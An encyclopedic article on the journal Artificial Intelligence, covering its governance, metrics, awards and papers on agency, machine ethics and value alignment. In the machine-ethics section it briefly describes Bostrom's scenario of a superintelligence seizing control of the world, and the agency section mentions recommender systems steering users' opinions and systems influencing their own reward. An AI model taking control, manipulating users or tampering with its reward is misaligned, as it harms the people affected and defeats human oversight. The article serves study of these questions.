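# The journal Artificial Intelligence and its papers on agents, ethics, alignment and reward

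## How the journal has been run, and how it stands, since 1970

*Artificial Intelligence* is a peer-reviewed journal that covers all of artificial intelligence research, from logic and planning to robotics and machine learning. Elsevier, a Dutch academic publisher, has published it since 1970, and researchers usually call it AIJ. It devotes a small share of its pages to AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing harm, and to alignment, the work of making such systems pursue what people want. But AIJ has published full statements of some ideas that safety researchers argue about. These include Yoav Shoham's "Agent-oriented programming" (1993), which describes programs in terms of beliefs and commitments, and "Reward is enough" (2021), in which David Silver and three colleagues argue that maximising a reward could account for intelligence.

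Bernard Meltzer founded the journal at the University of Edinburgh. He had given up electrical engineering to run the Metamathematics Unit, a small research group that wrote programs to prove theorems. According to the university's obituary, *Bernard Meltzer, pioneer in Artificial Intelligence*, he edited the journal until he retired on 31 December 1978. Bobrow's *Artificial intelligence in perspective* (1993) reports that the journal grew from one volume of 300 pages in 1970 to six volumes and almost 2,400 pages in 1991, and that its first fifty volumes contained almost 600 papers.

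### Governance, money and access

Elsevier publishes the journal, but the Artificial Intelligence Journal Division chooses its contents. Under a contract with Elsevier, the division solicits papers, has them reviewed, and passes the accepted ones to the company. The division belongs to IJCAI (International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence), which incorporated the journal's activities in 2002 and has a second division for the field's long-running annual conference. The journal's *Organization and Governance* page names two editors-in-chief, Sylvie Thiébaux of the Australian National University and the University of Toulouse, and Michael Wooldridge of the University of Oxford. Associate editors and an editorial board work under them, with separate editors for surveys and book reviews and for reports on AI competitions.

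A steering committee makes the larger organisational and financial decisions. According to IJCAI, it consists of the two editors-in-chief, two IJCAI trustee nominees and one nominee of the editorial board, and IJCAI's secretary-treasurer, Kristian Kersting, holds the same post on the committee. The IJCAI and journal websites list different current members. Both include Kersting, Nicholas Mattei and the two editors, but IJCAI adds Kate Larson and Shlomo Zilberstein, while the journal adds Rina Dechter and Zhi-Hua Zhou, so one list is presumably out of date.

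Elsevier's financial support leaves the editorial board about 160,000 US dollars a year to promote AI research. The board awards most of this through competitive open calls and uses the rest to help students take part in the IJCAI conference. The call that closed on 15 February 2026 had a budget of 80,000 dollars and a strong preference for in-person events.

AIJ is not fully open access, but IJCAI has negotiated a free way to read it. Anyone who lacks access can become an IJCAI affiliate at no cost, renew once a year, and read the journal on ScienceDirect, Elsevier's website. The Artificial Intelligence Journal's *Free Access to the AI Journal* lists the steps. IJCAI assures authors that their accepted papers will stay available to everyone this way. Elsevier also makes papers free to all readers after four years.

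### What the editors accept

The Artificial Intelligence Journal's *Call for Papers* lists sixteen areas of interest, including "ethical AI". The list is open-ended, and a paper on safety could equally fit under machine learning, multi-agent systems or reasoning under uncertainty.

The editors publish both results and "proposals for new ways of looking at AI problems", but they ask both kinds of paper to demonstrate "value and effectiveness". Papers on applications must show how a new method improves performance in its area, because the editors do not want another use of a conventional technique. Besides regular papers, they publish short research notes, reviews of a research field, position papers, book reviews and summaries of AI competitions. They occasionally run special issues, always with an open call.

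An older scope statement on the journal's former editorial website was somewhat narrower. The editors asked for "mature work" on computational accounts of intelligence, and they required a proposal for a new way of looking at a problem to demonstrate effectiveness, with no mention of value. They described an annual issue of surveys and a section for competitions, but not position papers or book reviews. The small change in wording probably helps conceptual work, because an author can argue for the value of a new framing without a working system to test. "Reward is enough", for example, defends a hypothesis and reports no new experiment.

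### Output, citations and speed

Citation figures support a more modest claim than the editors' description of AIJ, on the Artificial Intelligence Journal website, as the field's "longstanding premier journal". The impact factor, which is the average number of citations in one year to papers from the previous two, was 4.6 for 2024 and 4.7 for 2025. CiteScore, a measure from Elsevier's Scopus database that uses a four-year window, fell from 15 for 2024, in TU Dresden's *Artificial Intelligence* catalogue entry, to 11.9 for 2025, in the university's newer record. The 2025 figure no longer covers papers from 2021, which may explain part of the fall.

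Journal Metrics' *Journal decision profile* (2026), which draws on the open catalogue OpenAlex, ranks AIJ 493rd of 2,118 computer science journals by recent citations. Twenty-two per cent of the works AIJ published from 2021 to 2024 were among the most-cited tenth for their subfield and year, a little over twice the share expected by chance. The median work did about 10 per cent better than the benchmark for its field. AIJ published 71 works in 2018, an average of 128 a year from 2021 to 2024, and 110 in 2025. About 9 per cent of the records from 2021 to 2024 are items such as covers and contents pages, so AIJ published around 114 actual articles a year in that period.

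In the same data, the largest topic is logic, reasoning and knowledge, with 52 works in those four years. Explainable AI has 32, game theory and voting 31, reinforcement learning in robotics 23, and multi-agent systems and negotiation 21. None of the ten largest topics is specifically about ethics or safety.

The most similar journal is the Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research (JAIR), which covers the same field and has been free to read online since its first article in August 1993. It is non-profit, and its own history describes it as a "budgetless" enterprise that runs on donated labour and facilities. JAIR's impact factor for 2024 was 4.0, below AIJ's, but JAIR scores higher on the two-year average that Journal Metrics calculates from OpenAlex, with 4.1 to AIJ's 3.4.

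JAIR is also more open about its selectivity than AIJ, which has no published acceptance rate. JAIR's *Transparent publishing* (2026) gives the overall chance of acceptance for submissions from 2025 as 10.6 per cent, rising to 56.3 per cent for papers that pass the editors' initial screening. These figures imply that the editors reject about four in five submissions without review. The expected time to acceptance is 41.7 weeks.

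An editor at AIJ may reject a weak or out-of-scope paper without review. Otherwise, an associate editor recruits reviewers, usually three, and asks them to report within six to eight weeks. Because of recruitment and late reports, the average wait for a first decision is about 20 weeks, according to the journal's *About the Reviewing Process*. That average excludes papers rejected without review. A paper that needs major revision goes back to its authors and then through a second round of review. Editors rarely ask for major revision twice.

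The journal used to report a shorter average time to first decision. According to an older version of its *About the Reviewing Process*, there had been very long delays in the past, but the average had since been "well under 100 days" for several years. The more recent figure is twenty weeks, or 140 days. The comparison is loose because the older average may include quick rejections, which would lower it.

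### What the prizes have gone to

AIJ has given a Prominent Paper Award since 2012 and a Classic Paper Award since 2013. The journal's *AIJ Awards* page lists 34 winning papers up to 2026, and the classics among them include major works from the older, logical side of the field. STRIPS, by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson (1971), represents an action by the conditions it requires, the facts it makes true and the facts it makes false, so that a program can search for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Ray Reiter's default logic (1980) formalises how to draw a plausible conclusion and withdraw it when an exception turns up, such as concluding that a bird flies and then learning that it is a penguin.

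Two other classics matter more directly for the theory of agents. Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra (1998) set out how an agent can plan when it cannot see the full state of the world and has to act on probabilities. Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh (1999) introduced "options", which are extended courses of action, such as walking to the door, that a learning system can choose as if each were a single step. Shoham's paper on agent-oriented programming won in 2024.

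Both Prominent Paper winners of 2025 were about making AI systems easier to understand. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues compared two styles of explanation in a system that advises people with diabetes. Roberto Confalonieri and colleagues used ontologies, which are structured vocabularies of concepts, to make explanations of opaque models clearer. The 2026 winner, *Logic Tensor Networks*, combines first-order logic with deep learning.

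No winner up to 2026 is chiefly about alignment or safety. The explainability papers come closest, perhaps along with a 2015 paper by Craig Boutilier and colleagues on voting rules that aim to maximize the voters' total benefit. The awards committee has preferred other work, and it also had fewer safety papers in AIJ to choose from. Timing does not explain the gap well, because the Prominent Paper Award has always gone to papers between four and seven years old, and safety papers from the second half of the 2010s have already been old enough to win.

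### Why safety work usually appears elsewhere first

Most peer-reviewed technical safety research appears at conferences on machine learning and language processing, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,344 papers that ten conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. AIJ published about 730 works in the same six years, roughly one for every 95 papers at those conferences. AIJ would therefore have remained a minor venue for safety research even if its editors had heavily favoured the subject.

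Preprints appear even earlier. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), many researchers post a paper on arXiv, an open server without peer review, while they wait to hear from a conference. Safety research often appears first on arXiv, and much discussion appears only on online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review that covers only peer-reviewed work, lists both facts as limits on its findings.

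AIJ's review times help explain this. A first decision typically takes four and a half to five months. If the decision is major revision, rewriting and a second review can easily extend the process to most of a year. That delay is much more tolerable for a theorem about rational agents than for an experiment on a particular language model, which its maker may have replaced by the time the paper comes out.

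The founders of the Alignment Journal, a new peer-reviewed venue, argue that traditional journals are often slow, expensive, conservative and unfamiliar with the alignment literature and the problems behind it. They have an interest in saying so, since they were recruiting for an alternative. They also argue that conferences reward short-term gains in capability over conceptual understanding. The subjects they want to publish include the theory of agents and formal safety proofs, which they say conferences serve badly. AIJ has published on agents and formal reasoning for decades, so these subjects should fit its scope, and the obstacle is more likely to be delay or unfamiliarity.

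MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced in *The Alignment Journal* that the new journal opened for submissions in October 2026. The Alignment Journal pays its reviewers, with a bonus for early reports, and its founders hope eventually to publish papers about a month after submission. AIJ also has a faster route for some conference papers. The organisers of the 2026 IJCAI conference said they would invite a selection of distinguished papers to expedited review at AIJ or JAIR.

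### Agents, policies and rewards

A home heating controller that learns from experience can illustrate the basic terms in AIJ's papers on agents and reward. The controller is an agent, a system that receives observations (the temperature, the time, whether anyone is in) and chooses actions (boiler on or boiler off). Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it has observed, such as "heat when someone is in and the room is cold". Its reward is a number it receives at each step. Suppose the owner sets the reward at +1 for every hour that someone spends at home in a warm room, and −0.3 for every hour that the boiler runs. The owner is at home from six until ten in the evening, and the room takes an hour to warm up. Waiting until the owner arrives to start the boiler gives a total reward of 3 × 1 − 4 × 0.3 = 1.8 over the evening. Starting it at five gives −0.3 in the first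 hour but a higher total, 4 × 1 − 5 × 0.3 = 2.5. Reinforcement learning lets the controller look for the better policy by trial and error. It tries starting at different times, records the rewards that follow, and shifts towards the choices that raise the total.

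## From 1990: what it means for a machine to be an agent

The broad definition of an agent covers an ordinary thermostat as well as the heating controller that learns, so many researchers have wanted a stricter one that also requires an agent to have goals. In their survey *Intelligent Agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) report the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for agent researchers, just as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. AIJ has published several answers since 1990. The early ones describe an agent by its beliefs and intentions, much as we might describe a person. A more recent one uses experiments to test whether a system's behaviour changes when its actions have different effects.

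### Intention as a goal that persists

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, defined intention using a logic of belief, goals, action and time. They wanted a specification for artificial agents that would also approximate a theory of human action. They drew on the philosopher Michael Bratman, who argued that an intention is more than a strong desire. Someone who intends to be in Oslo on Monday has to work out how to get there, rules out plans that clash with the trip, and tries again if the first booking fails.

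To capture this, Cohen and Levesque define a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal φ if it believes that φ is not yet true, wants φ to become true later, and will not give up wanting it until it believes either that φ has come true or that φ never will. In slightly simplified notation:

P-GOAL(φ) = GOAL(later φ) ∧ BEL(not φ) ∧ [BEL(φ) or BEL(never φ) must hold before the agent drops GOAL(later φ)]

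An agent intends an action if it has a persistent goal of doing the action immediately after believing that it is about to do it. The belief condition excludes accidents, such as knocking over a vase that the agent wanted to get rid of.

The standard example of a side effect is a visit to the dentist, which Cohen and Levesque used in a 1987 paper. Suppose Ann intends to get a tooth filled and believes that fillings always hurt. In their logic, Ann can choose only among futures she believes possible, and her goals include whatever is true in all the futures she chooses. All of those futures contain a filling and therefore pain, so pain is one of her goals in a weak sense. But it is not a persistent goal. If the dentist offers an injection that prevents the pain, Ann will stop expecting and accepting pain, even though she has not suffered it and does not think it impossible. She will still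 want the filling. She therefore intends the filling but not the pain.

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, object that this solution needs Ann to change her mind at some point. If she always believes that the filling will hurt, Cohen and Levesque's definition no longer separates the two. Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and desire, hence the abbreviation BDI, and they weaken the link between beliefs and goals. For every world Ann believes possible, her goals must include some part of that world, but they may also include worlds she does not believe possible, such as one with painless fillings. However firmly she expects pain, she need not have it as a goal. She can still use the belief to plan, for example by packing a painkiller. This seems the better answer, since whether Ann intends to suffer should not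 depend on whether she might later revise a belief.

Rao and Georgeff also distinguish several ways of holding on to an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is no longer possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only while the intended result is still one of its goals. This has some practical importance for machines that people may need to redirect, because a change of goals would stop an open-minded machine but not a blindly committed one.

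The computer scientist Munindar Singh found more technical faults in Cohen and Levesque's theory in 1992. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, summarise three of them:

- An agent cannot intentionally do the same thing twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires it to believe that the thing has not yet been done.
- An agent cannot pursue two intentions at once unless it knows in advance exactly how to interleave the steps.
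- Given the theory's other assumptions, an agent's persistent goal can be bound to come true even if the agent does nothing about it.

Creel and colleagues repair the theory by tying each action to an expected outcome. A lumberjack can then intend a second chop, because he expects it to make a deeper cut than the first. They also assume that agents do not put things off forever. The revised theory is still based on the idea that an intention is a goal the agent keeps. Creel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the side-effect problem remains. The theory also still unrealistically implies that an agent believes every logical truth.

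### Programs with beliefs and commitments

Cohen and Levesque specify how an agent should behave but not how to build one. *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993) proposed a way to write such agents as programs. Shoham had coined the name in 1989. In object-oriented programming, a program consists of objects, which are bundles of data and procedures that send each other messages. In Shoham's framework, an agent is a special kind of object whose data make up a "mental state", with components such as beliefs, decisions, capabilities and obligations.

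His first language of this kind, AGENT0, extended the programming language Lisp. A programmer gives each agent a set of things it can do, some initial beliefs and commitments, and a set of commitment rules. Each rule commits the agent to an action if two conditions hold, one about the messages it has received and one about its beliefs. A booking agent, for instance, might commit to reserving a seat when a customer requests one and the agent believes a seat is free. Messages that inform an agent of something change its beliefs, while requests and "unrequests" usually change its commitments.

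The programmer decides what to call a belief in an AGENT0 program, so reading the program's list of beliefs is much less informative than it sounds. Shoham knew how easily such terms can be applied. In a 1990 report that Wooldridge and Jennings quote, he pointed out that we can coherently describe a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. He argued that we gain nothing by this, because we understand the switch well enough to describe it more simply as a mechanism.

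Wooldridge and Jennings define an agent as a system whose simplest consistent description requires terms such as belief and desire. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who called predicting behaviour in these terms the intentional stance. The stance works well for explaining why a menu opens when someone clicks on an icon, since a full technical account of the computer would be useless for that purpose. But this definition makes agency depend partly on the observer. A machine could stop being an agent without changing, because engineers need mental terms less as they understand it better.

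### The best program for a given machine

Wooldridge and Jennings also explain why it is hard to build an agent that acts by proving theorems about its beliefs and goals. Even ordinary first-order logic is undecidable, so no procedure can settle every question in it, and an agent in the real world often needs an answer by a deadline.

Stuart Russell addressed the problem of limited computation in "Rationality and intelligence", which AIJ published in 1997. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed. No real machine can do this in a complicated environment, because calculation takes time and the world changes in the meantime. Russell proposed a different standard, bounded optimality:

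l_opt = argmax over l in L_M of V(Agent(l, M), E, U)

Here M is the machine and L_M is the set of programs that can run on it. Agent(l, M) is the behaviour that program l produces on M, including any delays. E is the environment, U is a utility function that scores how events turn out, and V is the expected score. The bounded-optimal program, l_opt, is the one with the highest V.

Suppose a delivery robot loses one point for every minute it spends planning. Program A takes eight minutes to find a route worth 10 points, and program B takes one minute to find a route worth 7. A scores 2 overall and B scores 6, so B is the better program for this robot, although a perfectly rational agent would have taken A's route. On a computer eight times as fast, A would score 9 and B just under 7, so A would be better.

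Bounded optimality can replace perfect rationality as a target because some program always meets it. The target is the best program that the machine can run, whereas no machine can be perfectly rational. Bounded optimality also accounts for the time a program spends thinking, so a designer does not need a separate theory of when to stop deliberating. Finding the best program may still be very hard.

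However, Russell's formula does not help much with recognising goals. The formula takes the utility function as given, so someone has to decide what counts as success before comparing any programs. An engineer who comes across an unfamiliar system cannot use the formula to find out whether the system has a goal of its own.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents* (2022, published in AIJ in 2023), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues tried to identify agents and their goals without assuming either in advance. They defined an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because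 it would not grow if the pipe were wider.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the floor, and it ends up where it intended with probability 0.75. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand square otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it can get the cheese either by moving as intended to a square with cheese or by slipping to the other square when the cheese is there. Its chance of success is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. Choosing left succeeds with probability 0.30. Changing the ice or the usual place of the cheese can reverse the better choice:

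| Chance of going where it intends | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

A mouse that knows about these changes, perhaps from many earlier trials, will change its choice to match.

Kenton and colleagues represent this with two layers of variables. The object-level variables describe a single trial: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which determines how it depends on the variables that influence it. The mechanism for position is the slipperiness of the ice, the mechanism for success is the usual location of the cheese, and the mechanism for the choice is the mouse's decision rule. Pushing the mouse to the left on one trial changes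 only an object-level variable, so the mouse cannot adapt, but moving the cheese on every trial changes a mechanism, and the mouse can learn from that. An arrow from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule represents the mouse's response.

"Reasoning about causality in games", by Lewis Hammond and colleagues, which AIJ also published in 2023, takes the same approach to causes and policies in games with several decision-makers. It distinguishes changes that happen before the players choose their policies from changes that happen afterwards, when the players can no longer respond.

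### What the algorithms recover

Kenton and colleagues' first algorithm uses the results of experiments on both layers to work out which variables affect which others. For each pair, it compares experiments that change one variable and hold everything outside the pair fixed. If the other variable also changes, the algorithm draws an arrow to it.

The paper then distinguishes what the mouse wants for its own sake from what it wants only as a means. If experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get cheese wherever it stands, it will stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about its position only as a means. By contrast, its response to the cheese mechanism does not depend on any further effects of getting the cheese, and disappears only when the mouse's choice no longer makes a difference.

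A second algorithm uses these results to label the mouse's choice as a decision and the cheese as its utility. It groups linked decisions and utilities as one agent. The result is a game graph, a diagram of who decides what, with what information and for what purpose. A third algorithm converts a game graph back into a diagram of mechanisms.

Kenton and colleagues prove that the first two algorithms recover the correct game graph under five assumptions. Some are demanding. For example, every agent must respond optimally to every change, and experimenters must be able to set each mechanism however they like. This may be feasible in a software simulation but is rarely possible with people or large institutions.

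The method also makes mistakes when its assumptions fail. In an assistance game, a robot tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which it can learn about only by watching the person. Because the two share one utility, the second algorithm wrongly merges them into a single agent. The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves the cheese out of the diagram, the algorithm will label position as the mouse's goal.

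The method has nonetheless exposed errors in safety analysis. In 2021, Tom Everitt and colleagues proposed that a recommender system should maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. They concluded from a causal diagram that the system would have no incentive to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues, who include Everitt, found that this conclusion depends on where the user model comes from. If engineers train the user model on past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change its predictions, which will in turn change the recommender's policy. The system may then be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, which the original diagram does not show.

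Another case is the actor-critic system, in which one component (the actor) chooses actions using another component's (the critic's) predictions of their rewards. A modeller who treats only the critic as an agent will wrongly conclude that the system is not trying to influence its reward.

### The trained policy on its own

The definition gives less intuitive results for simple machines. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat is not an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent.

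Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning in the same way. The training process is an agent, because training in a different environment would produce a different policy. The trained policy is generally not an agent, because it is frozen and will not adapt if the effects of its actions change. They regard this as an insight, since simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

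It is still awkward for safety purposes, because the trained policy is what a company releases and what could do damage. A frozen policy can also be very flexible. If it has learned in many different environments, it may be able to notice that its actions have unusual effects and change course, and so would seem to pass the test without retraining.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox, Everitt and colleagues (2024) object that the earlier method requires a person to label by hand which variables are mechanisms, and that it gives only a yes-or-no answer. They replace it with a graded measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, which returns to Dennett's idea that we may attribute goals to a system if doing so helps us predict it.

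To calculate the measure, they take a possible goal and consider every level of success an agent could have in pursuing it. For each level, they construct the policy that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible. They then take the policy that best predicts the system's actual behaviour, and score how much better it predicts than random guessing does.

In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the mouse example, the mouse can see whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model predicts this behaviour with an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A system that cannot affect a goal scores zero for it. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese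 also scores 0.69, although they note that a minus sign could mark such cases.

This measure can be applied directly to a frozen policy, which makes it more useful than the adaptation test for examining a finished system. But it depends only on what the system does in the circumstances under study. Kenton and colleagues had criticised an earlier measure, by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, for the same limitation, because it could mistake the rock in the pipe for an agent. The new measure seems open to a similar mistake. If the pipe always has the same width, the goal of blocking it predicts the rock's size perfectly. An investigator would have to vary the width to see that the rock never adjusts, and so would probably want to use both the graded score and deliberate changes to the environment.

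Agents based on language models make the line between training and policy harder to draw. Their weights usually stay fixed while they work, but they can read about a change and act on it. If a user tells a coding agent that a command for copying files now deletes them, the agent will probably stop using the command. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because one can tell them about such changes in ordinary language, and the same reasoning would apply to these systems. Further experiments would be needed to show that the agent changed course because of the consequences. For instance, one could give it the same warning when the files made no difference to its task and see whether it still avoided the command.

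Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, studied how fully language models use their abilities to pursue a given goal. They estimated each model's abilities from its performance on subtasks, then compared its results on the whole task with what those abilities should have allowed. They tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and most fell short of full goal-directedness. Prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference.

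## From 2015: machine ethics, value alignment and safe reinforcement learning

An experiment can reveal a machine's goal without showing whether people should want the machine to have it. In March 2015 AIJ published a review of *Superintelligence*, a book on this question by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the review, *Ethical Guidelines for A Superintelligence*, the New York University computer scientist Ernest Davis (2014) accepts that a very capable AI could be dangerous but thinks Bostrom exaggerates how hard it would be to give one a sense of right and wrong.

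Bostrom worries that a machine far more intelligent than people could take control of the world and use it for whatever goal its makers had specified. A machine with the goal of making paperclips might turn the whole galaxy into paperclips. Even if its goal were to make exactly one million, it might use up the universe's resources checking its count. Its makers would therefore have to specify human values. Bostrom considers this very hard, because a definition of a moral term must eventually come down to operations a computer can carry out.

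Davis replies that ethics, as people now understand it, is one of the easier problems in AI. A machine that could manipulate people would have to know what they consider moral, and he sees no technical obstacle to making it follow the morality it already understands. He suggests that its makers choose a group of admirable dead people, whose opinions the machine cannot influence, and tell it: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." Davis means this as a minimum standard that would prevent extermination or enslavement, and does not propose it for everyday decisions. He also wants an off switch that the machine cannot block.

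The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, objected in its reply, *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, that an AI could understand human morality without becoming moral, just as a person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them. Davis's rule also has a timing problem. If programmers install it before the AI is intelligent, they have to define "admirable" and "disapprove" in code. If they wait until the AI can interpret those words, they need some other reason to trust its interpretation.

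Language models have since supported the first half of Davis's argument. They learn a great deal from ordinary text about what people disapprove of, and nobody had to solve ethics separately first. But MIRI's distinction still holds, because a model that can describe a moral rule does not always act on it.

### Checking a plan against a moral principle

Machine ethics is research on building moral judgement or moral constraints into machines. Much of it starts from principles more exact than Davis's rule. Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel applied several such principles to planning programs in *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans* (2019; journal version in AIJ, 2020). They judge a plan as a whole, because an action that does some harm now may be necessary for a much better result later. In their system, the modeller gives each action and each fact about the world a number, negative for morally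 bad and positive for morally good.

Their main example is the trolley problem. A runaway tram will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a lever to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Each death counts as −1 and each survival as +1. Pulling the lever therefore scores 5 − 1 = 4, and doing nothing scores 1 − 5 = −4. The utilitarian principle permits a plan only if no reachable outcome scores higher, so the bystander must pull the lever.

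The do-no-harm principle leads to the opposite conclusion. It forbids a plan if leaving out some of its actions would remove a harm from the final outcome. The bystander may not pull the lever, because the man on the side track would live without the pull. Doing nothing is permissible because an empty plan has no actions to leave out.

Lindner and colleagues also consider a version in which the bystander can stop the tram only by pushing a large man off a footbridge into its path. They score the push itself as bad. Their six principles give these verdicts:

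| Principle | What it requires of a plan | Pull the lever | Push the man | Difficulty of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deontology | No action is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden | Polynomial time |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable outcome is better | Permitted | Permitted | PSPACE-complete |
| Do no harm | Leaving out actions would not remove any harm | Forbidden | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
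| Asimov's first law | No other plan would avoid any of the harms | Forbidden | Forbidden | PSPACE-complete |
| No instrumental harm | No harm is a means to the goal | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |
| Double effect | Good aims, no bad actions, no harm as a means, and more good than bad overall | Permitted | Forbidden | co-NP-complete |

Deontology is quick to check because a program only has to look at each action once. For do-no-harm, it may have to consider every combination of actions that could be left out of the plan. Suppose a patient starts in pain, and a robot gives her a painkiller and then a drug that cancels it. Leaving out both actions would not help her, but leaving out only the second would, so the plan violates do-no-harm. A plan with 20 actions has about a million such combinations. "Co-NP-complete" means, roughly, that no known method avoids this kind of growth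 in the worst case.

Utilitarian checking is as hard as planning itself, which computer scientists believe is harder still. To prove this, Lindner and colleagues take an arbitrary planning problem and add two switches, each worth one point. The agent can flip the first at any time, but it can flip the second only after solving the original problem. A plan that flips only the first switch is permissible exactly when the original problem has no solution. A program that could check all such plans could therefore determine whether any given planning problem has a solution.

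These results concern the worst case, and ordinary plans may be much easier to check. Stenseke and Balkenius compared three simple decision programs in a simulation with ten moral situations in *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*. One program searched for the best action in each situation and then saved it as a rule. It did as well as a program that kept comparing consequences, with a twentieth of the computation. Stenseke and Balkenius add that in a real self-driving car, the computation needed for moral reasoning might be trivial compared with the car's other computation.

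The trolley model also assumes that the outcome of each action is known exactly. Kolker, Dennis and colleagues (2025) address the more realistic case, in which outcomes are uncertain and several moral theories may conflict, in *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning*.

### Weights for kidney patients

Lindner and colleagues leave the modeller to set the numerical moral values. Value alignment researchers often try to learn such values from the people a system serves or affects. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues did this for kidney exchanges in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (2020), published in AIJ.

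A kidney exchange helps patients who have a willing donor with an unsuitable kidney. If each of two patients can use the other's donor, they can swap. Longer cycles are possible too, and several countries use algorithms to find the best set of swaps. Sometimes two sets give the same number of transplants to different patients. A standard algorithm may then choose between them based on an arbitrary detail of the software.

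Freedman and colleagues first asked 100 people, recruited online, which characteristics of a patient should and should not affect priority for a kidney. Age had the most support, with 80 mentions in favour and 10 against, although the survey had used age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. The researchers gave each characteristic two possible values: 30 or 70 years old, one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. This gave eight patient profiles. A second group of 289 people then chose who should get a kidney in each of the 28 possible pairs of profiles, making 8,092 choices.

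To turn the choices into weights, the researchers used the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each profile a score p so that

probability of choosing i over j = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

The young light drinker in good health scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with a history of skin cancer scored 0.236. The model therefore predicts that people would choose the first over the second 1 / 1.236 = 81 per cent of the time. The old heavy drinker with a history of cancer scored 0.003.

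The adapted algorithm first finds the largest possible number of transplants, treating all patients equally. It then searches the sets of swaps that achieve this number for the one with the highest total score. A low-scoring patient can therefore be passed over for a higher-scoring one, but only if the number of transplants stays the same. Freedman and colleagues limited the weights in this way because nobody in the survey had compared, say, two young patients with three old ones.

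They ran 20 simulations, each covering five years of daily matching. Both the standard and the adapted algorithm matched about 61.7 per cent of patients overall. The standard one matched all profiles at about the same rate, but the adapted one matched the top profile nearly twice as often as the bottom one. Almost all of the difference was among pairs with hard-to-match blood types, such as those with a type O patient. The results were very similar when the researchers replaced the weights with evenly spaced numbers between 1 and 0.993 in the same order.

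Freedman and colleagues show that a survey can change who gets a kidney even when it is used only to break ties, but they do not recommend using their weights in a real exchange. Their participants may not represent the public, and the researchers say that patients, donors and doctors should take part in any real decision.

### Why the choice of weights is political

In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, also published in AIJ, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue that better surveys and statistics alone cannot settle such questions. They distinguish uncertainty about values, where a right answer exists and more data may reveal it, from indeterminacy, where people have not yet agreed on a standard, so there is no answer for the system to discover.

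Dobbe and colleagues take the idea of a hard choice from the philosopher Ruth Chang. In a hard choice, two options matter about equally but are so different in kind that neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang was writing about one person's decisions, and Dobbe and colleagues apply the idea to groups whose members have different interests and unequal power, which makes the choice political. In the kidney study, for example, somebody had to decide whether a patient's past drinking should count at all. The Bradley-Terry model can summarise how people answered once the question included drinking, but it provides no way to determine whether drinking should have been included.

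Dobbe and colleagues also criticise three common responses to disagreement about values:

- **Learning preferences from behaviour** works badly when there is little behaviour to observe, or when observing it would require surveillance.
- **Refusing to build a system** protects values that its designers have ignored, but may not lead to a fairer alternative.
- **Correcting measured bias** depends on a definition of fairness that different communities may not share.

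They propose that developers discuss a system with the people it affects at four stages: when they decide what the system is for, what information it will represent, what it will optimise, and how people will oversee it in use. They also propose that developers treat dissent as a reason to reconsider the design.

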